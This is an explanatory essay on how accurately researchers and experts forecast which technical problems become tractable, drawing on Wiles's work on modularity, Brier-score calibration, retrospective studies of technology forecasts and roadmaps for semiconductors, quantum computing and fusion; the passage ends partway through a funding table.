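# How well researchers forecast which technical problems will become tractable

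## What does it mean to forecast that a problem will become tractable?

Researchers choose their problems partly by guessing which ones will become tractable. A problem's tractability is how likely a given amount of effort is to solve it, or substantially advance it, in a given time. Funders, companies and governments rely on similar guesses, and some have written theirs down, so later readers can compare the forecasts with the outcomes. Forecasting tractability has a practical use in AI alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. An alignment research agenda is a sustained line of work based on a shared bet about which approach will achieve that. It takes a long time to see whether an agenda has succeeded, because the systems that will most need its methods do not exist yet, and a method that works on today's models may fail on more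 capable ones.

### Five forecasts inside one choice

In 1986 the mathematician Andrew Wiles learned of Ken Ribet's proof that the modularity conjecture, if true, would imply Fermat's Last Theorem. Both were open problems. Fermat's Last Theorem, which dates from 1637, says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than two. The modularity conjecture says that every elliptic curve (a kind of cubic equation) with rational coefficients corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form. Wiles dropped his other research and worked on the conjecture in secret for seven years. He announced a proof in 1993, learned that it had a gap, and closed the gap in September 1994.

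His decision rested on at least five forecasts, and he held them with very different degrees of confidence.

Wiles had little doubt that someone could prove the conjecture. In *Interview with Abel Laureate Sir Andrew Wiles* (Raussen, 2016), he explained that it was a roadblock in the middle of modern mathematics, so number theorists could not leave it alone for another five hundred years as they could Fermat. He was much less sure when a proof would come. In NOVA's *Solving Fermat*, he allowed that the methods he needed might be a century off, so he could be on the right track and still be "living in the wrong century". Two well-placed colleagues recalled being more pessimistic in NOVA's *The Proof* (1997). John Coates, who had supervised Wiles as a research student, thought he would probably not see a proof in his lifetime, and Ribet considered the conjecture completely inaccessible.

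Wiles also took a risk in choosing his approach. Mathematicians could state the conjecture in geometric, arithmetic or analytic terms, and the only cases they had already proved had analytic proofs. Wiles chose the arithmetic approach, partly because it was what he knew, and he conceded to Raussen that "I could have been wrong". He was right about the broad approach but twice wrong about the details. He began with Iwasawa theory, a technique from his student days, and got stuck. In 1991 he switched to a newer method due to Matthias Flach and Victor Kolyvagin, and the gap turned up in that part of the argument. The final proof combined the two methods.

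Another kind of forecast is about which of several problems will be solved first. In 2016, Wiles expected the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, to be proved before the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which concerns the rational solutions of elliptic curves. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) marks the announcement, on 20 November 2026, of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Taiwanese reporter 陳 (2026) writes in *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* that Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer had only partial results by the end of that month. Wiles was right, but a random choice between the two problems would have had a 50% chance of being right.

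Whether a solution will matter is a separate question from when it will come. Wiles thought Fermat's Last Theorem was narrow, a single equation whose solution might help with nothing else, but he considered the modularity conjecture one of the big problems of number theory. This judgment strongly influenced his decision to work on it. He told NOVA that even partial results on the conjecture would be worthwhile mathematics, so his work could be valuable even if he was wrong about when a proof would come. Importance is easily confused with imminence, and ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which language models ranked by importance, explicitly warns that it is not a forecast of which problems will be solved next.

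People can be good at one of these forecasts and poor at another, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the crowd on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from volunteers, expected a proof around 2035 just before one appeared, and as recently as July 2026 had expected one in the 2040s. Many users leave old forecasts unchanged, he notes, so the crowd's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. The crowd was right that a proof would come but about nine years off on the date. Number theorists also had a fair idea of the route. Wiles pointed out in 2016 that they already understood why an analogue of the hypothesis holds in a neighbouring setting, called function fields, and felt they ought to be able to translate the argument. The 2026 proof descends from just such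 an argument, but knowing the likely route had not enabled anyone to predict how long a proof would take.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Probability forecasts can fail in calibration or in discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 30% of the problems given a 30% chance get solved. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the problems that get solved than to those that don't, whatever the overall level. A forecaster can have either without the other. For example, *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) points out that a forecaster who always states the base rate (how often similar past attempts succeeded) has good calibration but no discrimination.

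*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. A forecaster who gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who says 50% every day is also perfectly calibrated in the long run, but that forecast is useless for telling rainy days from dry ones.

The usual way to put both qualities into one number is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

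B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, zero is perfect, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed this score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) because other scoring schemes gave weather forecasters a reason to predict something they did not believe. (His version adds up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are double the ones here.) Under his rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper.

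An invented example shows what the score does and does not capture. In 2026, four people each estimate the probability that mathematicians will solve each of four problems, A, B, C and D, by the end of 2030. Mathematicians solve A in 2028, B in 2030, C in 2034 and D in 2039.

| Forecaster | A (solved) | B (solved) | C (still open) | D (still open) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedger | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
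| Specialist | 80% | 70% | 30% | 10% | 0.06 |
| Latecomer | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.29 |
| Gambler | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 0.41 |

Asked for dates, the latecomer names 2036, 2038, 2042 and 2047, which puts the problems in the right order but is eight years late on every one. The latecomer's squared gaps for the 2030 question are 0.49, 0.64, 0.01 and 0.0025, and their average of 0.29 is worse than the score of the hedger, who knows nothing. A student choosing which problem to work on should still rely on the latecomer and ignore the hedger, because the latecomer has the order right. But a funder deciding whether a four-year grant is long enough should not take the latecomer's dates at face value.

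The deadline also matters. If the question had closed at the end of 2027, with all four problems still open, the latecomer would have scored 0.04 and the specialist 0.31 with the same percentages. When a record covers only one horizon, a pessimist can look like a good forecaster just because that horizon was short.

Foster and Hart measure the two qualities separately by grouping into one bin all the occasions on which a forecaster gave the same probability. The Brier score equals a calibration score (the average squared gap between each bin's stated probability and the frequency with which its events happened) plus a refinement score (the variation in outcomes within the bins). In their rain example, a forecaster who says 75% on every wet day and 25% on every dry one sorts the days perfectly, so the refinement score is zero, and the whole Brier score of 1/16 comes from the gap between the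 stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. *Calibration in Context* (2026) uses an equivalent split, in which the average score is miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is what a forecaster would score by stating the overall frequency every time.

That last term is the right baseline, and it is often not 0.25. If one problem in ten gets solved, a person who knows nothing about any particular problem can score 0.09 by saying 10% every time, so a specialist who also scores 0.09 has shown no skill.

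The distinction also matters because bad probability labels are much easier to correct than bad sorting. If events that a forecaster rated at 70% have happened 40% of the time, a reader can treat the next 70% as 40% and keep the forecaster's ordering. Foster and Hart prove that a running correction of this kind works in the long run for any sequence of outcomes, but a researcher who makes three or four large bets in a career produces too few outcomes to use it.

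### Inside view and outside view

Forecasters can base their probabilities on an inside view, which uses the details of the problem at hand, or an outside view, which uses the base rate of similar cases. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, traces the distinction to a team he joined in the 1970s to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision-making. Based on their own plans, the members expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. According to the account in McKinsey Quarterly, about 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years; *Kahneman's planning anecdote* quotes an earlier telling that puts the chance of failure at even odds. The team stopped discussing this forecast, carried on, and finished some eight years later. The outside view was much more accurate in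 that case, but it depends on finding cases that really are similar, and people can disagree about which those are for a new kind of research problem. Many forecasters use both views, starting from the base rate and moving away from it only as far as the reliability of their inside knowledge warrants (statisticians call the pull back towards the base rate shrinkage).

### Why track records are hard to read

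Checking old forecasts usually takes judgment. Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more on behalf of a grant-making foundation. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* concludes that we can learn little from past exercises, largely because of how people made and recorded the forecasts.

Vague wording often makes these forecasts hard to score. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it gave no level of accuracy. Forecasts also usually lack a degree of confidence, which makes a hit rate hard to interpret. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. Even in mathematics, the wording of a problem can leave room for dispute. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a fluid under an external force can blow up in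 finite time, which bears on the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. The institute said that the problem appeared to be settled, while critics objected that the specially designed force exploited a loophole in the question, as 陳 reports. People could therefore disagree about whether a forecast of a solution by 2030 had come true.

Loose wording also leaves more to the discretion of the judge, who normally knows what happened. Another 1964 forecast was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser observes that the growth of the internet makes this true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. A judge who has lived with the internet will find it natural to read the forecast as prescient. The remedy is to set the criterion before the outcome is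 known, which few of the old forecasting exercises did.

People also remember forecasts selectively. Muehlhauser notes that believers in long-range forecasting cite a few prescient examples, while skeptics cite a few that were badly wrong. Even if every example is reported accurately, neither list shows how often forecasts come true, because dull forecasts that came roughly true make poor anecdotes.

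Many research forecasts are also conditional, such as a forecast that a problem will become tractable within ten years given adequate funding. If the funding never comes, the forecast is neither right nor wrong, and the success rate depends on how the scorer counts it. If six of twenty forecasts come true and eight never get their funding, counting the unfunded ones as failures gives a success rate of 30%, while leaving them out gives 50%. A funder deciding what to support needs the 50% figure, and someone predicting what the world will look like needs the 30% figure.

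Research forecasts can also change the outcome they predict. Ribet told NOVA that because he thought the modularity conjecture was inaccessible, he did not even think about trying to prove it. If every number theorist had reasoned this way, the conjecture would have stayed open and the pessimistic forecasts would have been correct. Confident forecasts have the opposite effect by drawing in people and money. When a forecast by influential people comes true, they may have judged the problem well, or their forecast may have attracted the effort that solved it. Their hit rate alone cannot distinguish between the two.

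The number of failed attempts is the hardest figure to recover. Wiles told almost nobody about his work on the modularity conjecture for most of seven years. If he had got nowhere, his colleagues would have noticed a quiet spell, but no one would have recorded a failed attempt. For most fields, nobody knows how many such attempts there are for each famous success, so nobody knows the base rate. In a rare case where the number of attempts is known, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) compares these with the roughly 4,000 problems the company had posed to its model. The success rate is about 9%, or about 6% if only full solutions count, against 45% in an earlier announcement by the company. Human researchers seldom publish the problems they tried and gave up on, so a success rate drawn only from published work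 leaves those out.

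## How often have long-range technology forecasts come true?

Researchers who checked old technology forecasts have reported success rates from about 10% to almost 90%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a success, though the forecasters also differed in skill. Most of the forecasts were about whether a technology would exist or be in use by some date. That depends on money and demand as well as on tractability, so these records are only indirect evidence of how well people judge research problems.

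*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from that half-century with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. This is a lenient test, because a prediction without a deadline can count as on the way indefinitely. Expertise in the particular technology made no difference to accuracy, and general technical expertise made little or none. Predictions about the effects of a technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself.

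### Computing and everything else

The best-known list of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts from industry and universities rated each forecast on a five-point scale. A forecast passed if its average rating was at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had materialised. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% passed. The experts gave some of their best ratings to business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of their worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

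About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication came true, compared with no more than 50% in any of the other eight fields. Albright attributes the higher rate to sustained trends in cost and capability that were already visible in 1967.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. They gave a separate list of 25 less likely innovations even odds, give or take a factor of five, or chances of 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave the main 100 chances above 83%. Giving each of the main 100 a 90% chance would earn a Brier score of 0.45 if 45 came true, much worse than the 0.25 for giving each a 50% chance. Muehlhauser allows that they may have meant something weaker, and they denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

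Military forecasts scored much higher overall but showed a similar divide between fields. Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) collected 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army, which also employed both authors, judged the forecasts. A forecast counted as entirely true if someone in any technologically developed country had built and tested such a system, offered it for sale, or put it to at least experimental use. Judges could also give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

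A forecast counted as a hit if one working system existed anywhere in the world, and some forecasts were easy to meet, such as "a system will use automated target recognition". However, the judges scored the forecasts two years before the deadline, and the study removed the original caveats, turning "possible if the research goes well" into a flat prediction, both of which made hits less likely. Some of the forecasts also contradict each other, and a reader in 1999 would have had no way to tell which to believe. For example, one source said that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, while two others expected an aircraft's laser to be able to destroy other aircraft.

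Kott and Perconti also used a looser standard, counting a forecast as correct if it pointed to an area where research had advanced significantly and was still active. By that standard, 89% were correct. A research agenda could meet the same standard for decades without anyone solving its central problem.

### Method and horizon

The US Department of Defense commissioned a larger set of studies to get a baseline for comparing new forecasting methods. Analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. After a first round of about 300 forecasts, Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, concluded that only two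 of nine attributes affected accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Kott and Perconti quote the success rates as 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones.

Carie Mullins, one of the analysts, extended the work in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to check 1,055 of them. Again, forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones, but the team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

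Muehlhauser's foundation then commissioned a study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to energy as well as technology. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents and found that 152 of them, or 35%, had succeeded. The technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, more than double the 14% from the earlier study under the same rule. Forecasts of more than 20 years were about as accurate as ten-year forecasts, succeeding 36% of the time compared with 34%. But the rule allows longer forecasts a larger error, since a 30-year forecast may miss by nine years and a ten-year forecast by only three.

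The effect of a forecasting method is also hard to separate from the effects of the people who used it and the subjects they chose. In the 2018 study, quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48% of the time and expert opinion 16%. However, a single NASA document supplied half of the successful quantitative forecasts. Without that document, quantitative forecasts succeeded less than 40% of the time, about the same as forecasts from models. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study.

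Later figures from Mullins cast doubt on Fye and colleagues' conclusion that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. In the sample that Mullins used for statistical tests, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true at any date, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts from quantitative trends. This gives researchers less reason to trust their own sense of what is possible and use trends only for dates.

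The figures do not support Mullins's claim that every method beat an uninformed guess. Expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, while a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, assuming each event falls within a 59-year span. Mullins tested whether each method was worse than guessing, and took a lack of proof that it was worse to mean that it was better.

### Expert panels and the Delphi method

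Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote the 1964 study for RAND, an American research organisation, and it helped make the Delphi method famous. In a Delphi survey, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own over several rounds. This pools their knowledge without letting the most senior or talkative person sway the rest. Japan's government has used the method for national technology surveys since the early 1970s.

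Mullins could check 61 of Gordon and Helmer's forecasts, and 11 (18%) succeeded. Some were hard to judge because the predicted thing seemed to exist already. One was that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942, so the analysts assumed they had misunderstood the forecast.

The expert forecasts that came true did so about six years earlier than predicted, on average. This average leaves out predicted events that have still not happened, so it does not show that the experts were too cautious.

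Other panels have done much better. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 Delphi study that predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen and nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time. In *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, Shekelle and Goldman (2018) followed up a 2001 panel that had estimated the chances of breakthroughs in Alzheimer's disease and cardiovascular disease over the next 20 years. In 2017 a second panel judged 15 of the 17 predictions to be close to correct or "directionally correct", which is an easy standard to meet. The first panel had also failed to predict three breakthroughs that had happened by then.

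### What counts as a hit

Between 2001 and 2005, MIT's magazine *Technology Review* picked 40 technologies that it expected to have a profound impact on the economy soon. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked up their sales, mostly for 2015. Only four had passed $10 billion: data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage. Fourteen were below $100 million, and Funk set aside seven more because the terms were too vague to match with any sales figures. Funk also found eight technologies above $10 billion that the magazine had never picked, including smartphones, cloud computing and social networking.

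Sales are a poor measure of tractability. Researchers could solve every technical problem in quantum wires, one of the 2005 picks, and the technology would still fail this test if nobody bought it. Natural language processing, a 2001 pick, counts as a miss because its 2015 sales were below $5 billion, yet the field produced today's chatbots. Funk replies that forecasts stop being useful beyond ten or fifteen years, and that missing smartphones was a bigger failure than picking technologies with small markets. That may be true for investors, but the language processing pick would have been good advice for a student choosing a research field in 2001.

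Funk also rates the magazine below Kahn and Wiener, but Albright's judges assessed whether an innovation had materialised, not how much it earned. Across all the studies, the success rate is more closely related to how hard the test was to pass than to the length of the forecast.

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as a hit | Who judged | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funk | 40 magazine picks | 10–14 | Sales above $10 billion | Funk, from market reports | 10% |
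| Fye and colleagues | Long-range forecasts among about 300 | 11 or more | Happened within the 30% margin | Consultancy analysts | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 from 16 documents | 10 or more | Happened within the 30% margin | Analysts at the same consultancy | 35% |
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 | Had materialised, on average rating | 8 experts | About 45% |
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Varied | Fulfilled or on the way | Wise | Under 50% |
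| Kott and Perconti | 81 military statements | 20–29 | Existed anywhere, with partial credit | 10 US Army scientists | 76% |
| Shekelle and Goldman | 17 medical predictions | 20, judged after 16 | Close or directionally correct | Clinical experts | 88% |

The measured accuracy of forecasts also depends on who judges them. Muehlhauser notes that Albright's eight experts differed greatly in how many of the 100 innovations they thought had occurred. They largely agreed about satellite broadcasts to homes, which are easy to recognise, but disagreed about vaguer items such as new techniques for keeping fit.

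### How much the studies settle

Muehlhauser knew most of these studies when he concluded in 2019 that past forecasting exercises teach us little, partly because the forecasts were vaguely worded and lacked probabilities, and partly because the studies lack a good baseline. For example, nobody in 1967 asked a group of educated people about the same 100 innovations, so we can't tell whether 45% reflects skill or an easy list. Forecasters can build a good record by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. The Tauri Group's work includes random-guess baselines, but Muehlhauser does not find them convincing.

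Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. One from 1980 said that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the analysts in the 2018 study had no figures for that exact year and had to guess in part. They could not verify 43% of the usable forecasts. If technologies that never arrived leave fewer documents than those that did, the 35% success rate is too high.

The forecasters also had little reason to aim for accuracy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check them. None of the studies randomly assigned forecasters to different methods, which would have given firmer evidence about which methods work. It is also unclear how far these findings apply to other kinds of forecasts, such as a grantmaker's guess about what a project will achieve.

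These objections weaken the headline percentages most. Comparisons within a study are more reliable, because the same judges applied the same standard to every forecast. Forecasts about computing and information technology were more accurate than others in Albright, in Kott and Perconti, and in Fye and colleagues, which used three different scoring methods. Part of this advantage might come from statements that were easier to get right, but it is the most consistent result in this literature.

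### The famous dismissals

People who argue that experts cannot see breakthroughs coming usually cite a few famous failures instead of these averages. In *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord warns against betting our lives on eminent scientists' confident dismissals of a technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had earlier made a similar argument using the same three stories. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine", and the next morning Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and by the end of 1942 Fermi was running the first reactor. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that people would not fly for 50 years, and he and his brother flew two years later.

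Michael Aird agrees with the warning, but argues in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020) that the stories are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because of details in Ord's footnotes.

Rutherford's dismissal annoyed Szilard so much that he set out to prove it wrong, so the forecast helped cause its own failure. Historians disagree about when Szilard had the idea and how much of the puzzle he had solved. Rutherford may even have been hiding what he saw as a potential weapon. One reader of Aird's essay replied that the link with Szilard makes technology look even less predictable, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his remark to lead to a discovery.

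When someone asked Fermi what he meant by "remote possibility", he said 10%. A single 10% forecast is little evidence of how well calibrated he was. Another reader objected that people who heard only the word "remote" would still have been misled. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who was in the room, made much the same point when he said that 10% is not remote if you might die of it.

The only evidence for Wright's prediction is a speech he gave in Paris in 1908, when he was already famous for flying. He may have embellished the story, or he may have made the prediction to his brother out of frustration, without meaning it as a forecast. Either way, it was a private remark, so it has little bearing on how much to trust experts' public forecasts.

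Aird's broader objection is that people looking for failures will find some whether experts are right 99% or 1% of the time. If experts had made 1,000 confident dismissals and 990 were correct, there would still be ten failures to choose from. The objection is weaker when the examples come from a small pool. If flight and nuclear energy are among the 100 most important technologies in history, and leading experts badly misjudged both, then the failure rate for such technologies is at least 2%. Even that rate may be high enough to worry Ord, who is concerned with mistakes that would be disastrous for humanity.

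None of the three stories shows how often expert dismissals turn out to be wrong. The closest evidence is from Wise's study, in which predictions that things would stay the same did not differ significantly in accuracy from predictions of change.

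## Do technology roadmaps predict progress or help to cause it?

The people who write technology roadmaps often do the work or pay for it, whereas most of the forecasters in those studies had little power over the technologies they wrote about. A roadmap sets dated targets for a technology and lists the obstacles to each one, noting which have known solutions. Companies, laboratories and governments can then plan around the same dates. This makes it especially hard to tell whether a target met on time reflects the experts' foresight or the effort the roadmap attracted.

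### Chips and the red brick wall

The best-known roadmap is the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The US chip industry began it as a national roadmap in 1992, and Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998. A group of 1,288 experts in 15 working groups revised the roadmap's targets for the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2005 Edition* (ITRS, 2005). Just over half worked for chipmakers, about a fifth for suppliers of equipment and materials, and about a fifth for universities and other research bodies.

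The experts started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, and worked out what the industry would have to be able to make in each of the next 15 years to stay on that trend. For example, memory chips would need a half-pitch (half the distance from one metal line to the next) of 80 nanometres in 2005, 32 in 2013 and 14 in 2020.

A colour code showed how close the industry was to meeting each target. The best rating meant manufacturers already had a solution and were optimising it. Yellow meant they knew of a solution but still had to develop it, and another marking meant they would have to start production with a stopgap. Red meant nobody knew of a manufacturing solution. People in the industry called the red region of the tables the "Red Brick Wall". In his slides, *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), the computer engineer Andrew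 Kahng, who worked on the roadmap, also defined a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars of research and development.

Red could stand for two opposite forecasts. Sometimes the experts agreed that the industry would reach the target eventually, perhaps late, but had little confidence in any proposed method. At other times they agreed that it never would, because a workaround would make the target irrelevant or because progress would stop. A red target that the industry missed could therefore count as a correct forecast or a wrong one.

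Chipmakers always seemed close to problems they had no known way to solve. In ITRS's 2001 edition, most of the red areas, which marked such problems, were within five years, yet chipmakers kept shrinking their circuits for much longer than that. They even moved faster than earlier plans. An older schedule in Kahng's slides put the half-pitch of memory chips at 100 nanometres in 2005 and 70 in 2008. ITRS's 2005 edition listed 80 nanometres for 2005 and 70 for 2006.

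Chipmakers overcame some of the obstacles in roughly the way the experts expected. In the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition* (ITRS, 2007), the working group on transistors thought the usual flat design would have problems at the 22-nanometre generation, partly because of leaking current. It expected manufacturers to switch eventually to designs with more than one gate, the part that turns the current on and off. Intel began selling 22-nanometre chips with such transistors in 2012.

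Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. The best production machines of the 2000s used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. When an American consortium began developing EUV in 1997, chipmakers hoped to have it in their factories by the mid-2000s, but Samsung didn't start volume production with it until 2018, and TSMC followed in 2019. During the delay, chipmakers got finer lines from 193-nanometre light by putting water between the lens and the wafer and by printing a single layer in several passes. They kept shrinking their circuits without the tool many of them had expected to need, so experts could predict the trend correctly even if they were wrong about how the industry would sustain it.

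Processor clock speeds, which measure how many cycles a chip completes per second, fell far short of the roadmap. According to Kahng, the 2001 edition projected that they would double about every three years until 2010 and then every five years until 2016. At that rate, a 2-gigahertz processor from 2001 would have been followed by one running at about 16 gigahertz in 2010 and 37 in 2016. Most desktop processors in 2010 ran at between 3 and 4 gigahertz. Intel had cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz chip in 2004, but the 2005 edition of the ITRS still listed clock rate among the industry's improvement trends. The 2007 edition predicted that it would become particularly difficult to control the power wasted by idle transistors while also meeting aggressive performance targets. To limit heat, manufacturers put several processor cores on a chip instead of making one core run faster.

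The industry dropped at least one target altogether. In 2005 the roadmap committee said that in 2012 factories would start volume production on silicon wafers 450 millimetres across. Chipmakers gave up on the change in the mid-2010s and still use 300-millimetre wafers.

### The quantum computing roadmap

Quantum computing was a much younger field when it got its first roadmap. In January 2002 a panel of experts met to write it for the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), which funded research for the US intelligence agencies. The panel released a first version that December and a revised one, *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (ARDA, 2004), in April 2004.

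A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1 but easily lose them. Error correction protects the information by spreading one "logical" qubit over several physical ones and repeatedly checking them for errors. In 2004, a few groups could perform a handful of operations on a handful of qubits, while most of the field still worked with one qubit.

The panel's goals for 2007 were to encode a logical qubit in several physical ones, correct its errors repeatedly, and transfer its state accurately to another set of physical qubits. It estimated that this would take about ten physical qubits. The goal for 2012 was to implement a concatenated error-correcting code, in which the qubits of one code are encoded in another. The panel expected this to take about 50 physical qubits, which would be enough to run a simple algorithm on several logical qubits and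 would approach the limit of what an ordinary computer can simulate.

The panel called its 2012 objective "a desired outcome, not a prediction", but also thought it "realistic to predict" small-scale error-tolerant quantum computing within a decade. Most commenters on the first version thought the goals were ambitious yet attainable. The revised version raised the possibility of a faster timetable.

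Researchers missed both dates. In 2011 a group in Innsbruck repeatedly corrected one type of error in a logical qubit made of three ions. A team at Honeywell corrected both basic types in 2021, using ten ions. Its successor company, Quantinuum, transferred the state of a logical qubit with high accuracy in 2024. The panel's estimate of ten physical qubits was about right, but its date was off by at least 14 years.

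The 2012 goal was also out of reach at the time. The WIDE Project (2012), a Japanese research group, described how to arrange 53 qubits for a single operation between two logical qubits. It expected experimental tests of this kind of error correction to become feasible "in the coming years". Google built a 53-qubit processor in 2019 but ran it without error correction. In 2023 a team led by Harvard researchers ran simple algorithms on up to 48 logical qubits, though it relied largely on detecting errors and discarding the affected runs.

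As of 2026, researchers have met all three of the 2007 goals. The 2012 goal is harder to score because it names a method. Much of the field has since turned to the surface code, a different way of correcting errors, so a strict judge might not count most of the progress made after that change. If scale and purpose matter more than method, researchers arguably reached the goal in the early 2020s, about a decade late. The 2007 goals were also ambiguous, because they included repeated error correction, which the panel's progress tables list among the steps towards 2012.

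The panel did much better at identifying promising approaches. It unanimously refused to choose a single best one, because "the ultimate technology may not have even been invented yet", and tracked several. Its list included trapped ions, superconducting circuits and neutral atoms, the technologies that Honeywell, Google and the Harvard team used. But the list was long, so this was an easier test than naming the best approach in advance.

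The roadmap also influenced funding. ARDA and the US Army Research Office asked applicants for quantum computing grants to explain how their work would follow the roadmap or go beyond it. This may have sped up progress, but researchers still missed the roadmap's dates.

### Fusion and the money that never came

In the 1970s the US government planned to build a power station that would run on nuclear fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei that powers the sun. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (Energy Research and Development Administration, 1976) set out five possible schedules, called "Logics", each of which tied the opening of a demonstration reactor to a level of funding.

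| Schedule | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | An arbitrary level of basic research | Perhaps never | Not given |
| Logic II | Growing, but slow enough to limit progress | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Ample but limited | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Seldom a constraint | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | All reasonable requests met at once | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

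Logic II was slower than Logics III and IV but would have cost more in total, because the programme would have paid running costs for longer.

The dates also depended on early physics results. The leading design was the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped device that holds hot gas in place with magnetic fields. Under Logic III, a tokamak demonstration reactor might open in 1995 if those results were good or 2005 if they were disappointing. The planners also allowed for results so poor that they would have to reassess the whole approach.

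The government chose a slower pace than Logic III. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) reports that a 1980 law set a target of the year 2000 for a demonstration reactor, but Congress never appropriated the money that the law authorised for it. Funding levelled off in the early 1980s and then fell. The U.S. Department of Energy (1985) recalled the earlier goal of a working reactor by 2000 and explained that changes in energy and economic circumstances had altered its priorities.

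The next table compares ERDA's schedules with what Congress appropriated, using Rowberg's inflation adjustment to convert the appropriations to 1978 dollars.

| Fiscal year | Logic II | Logic III | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
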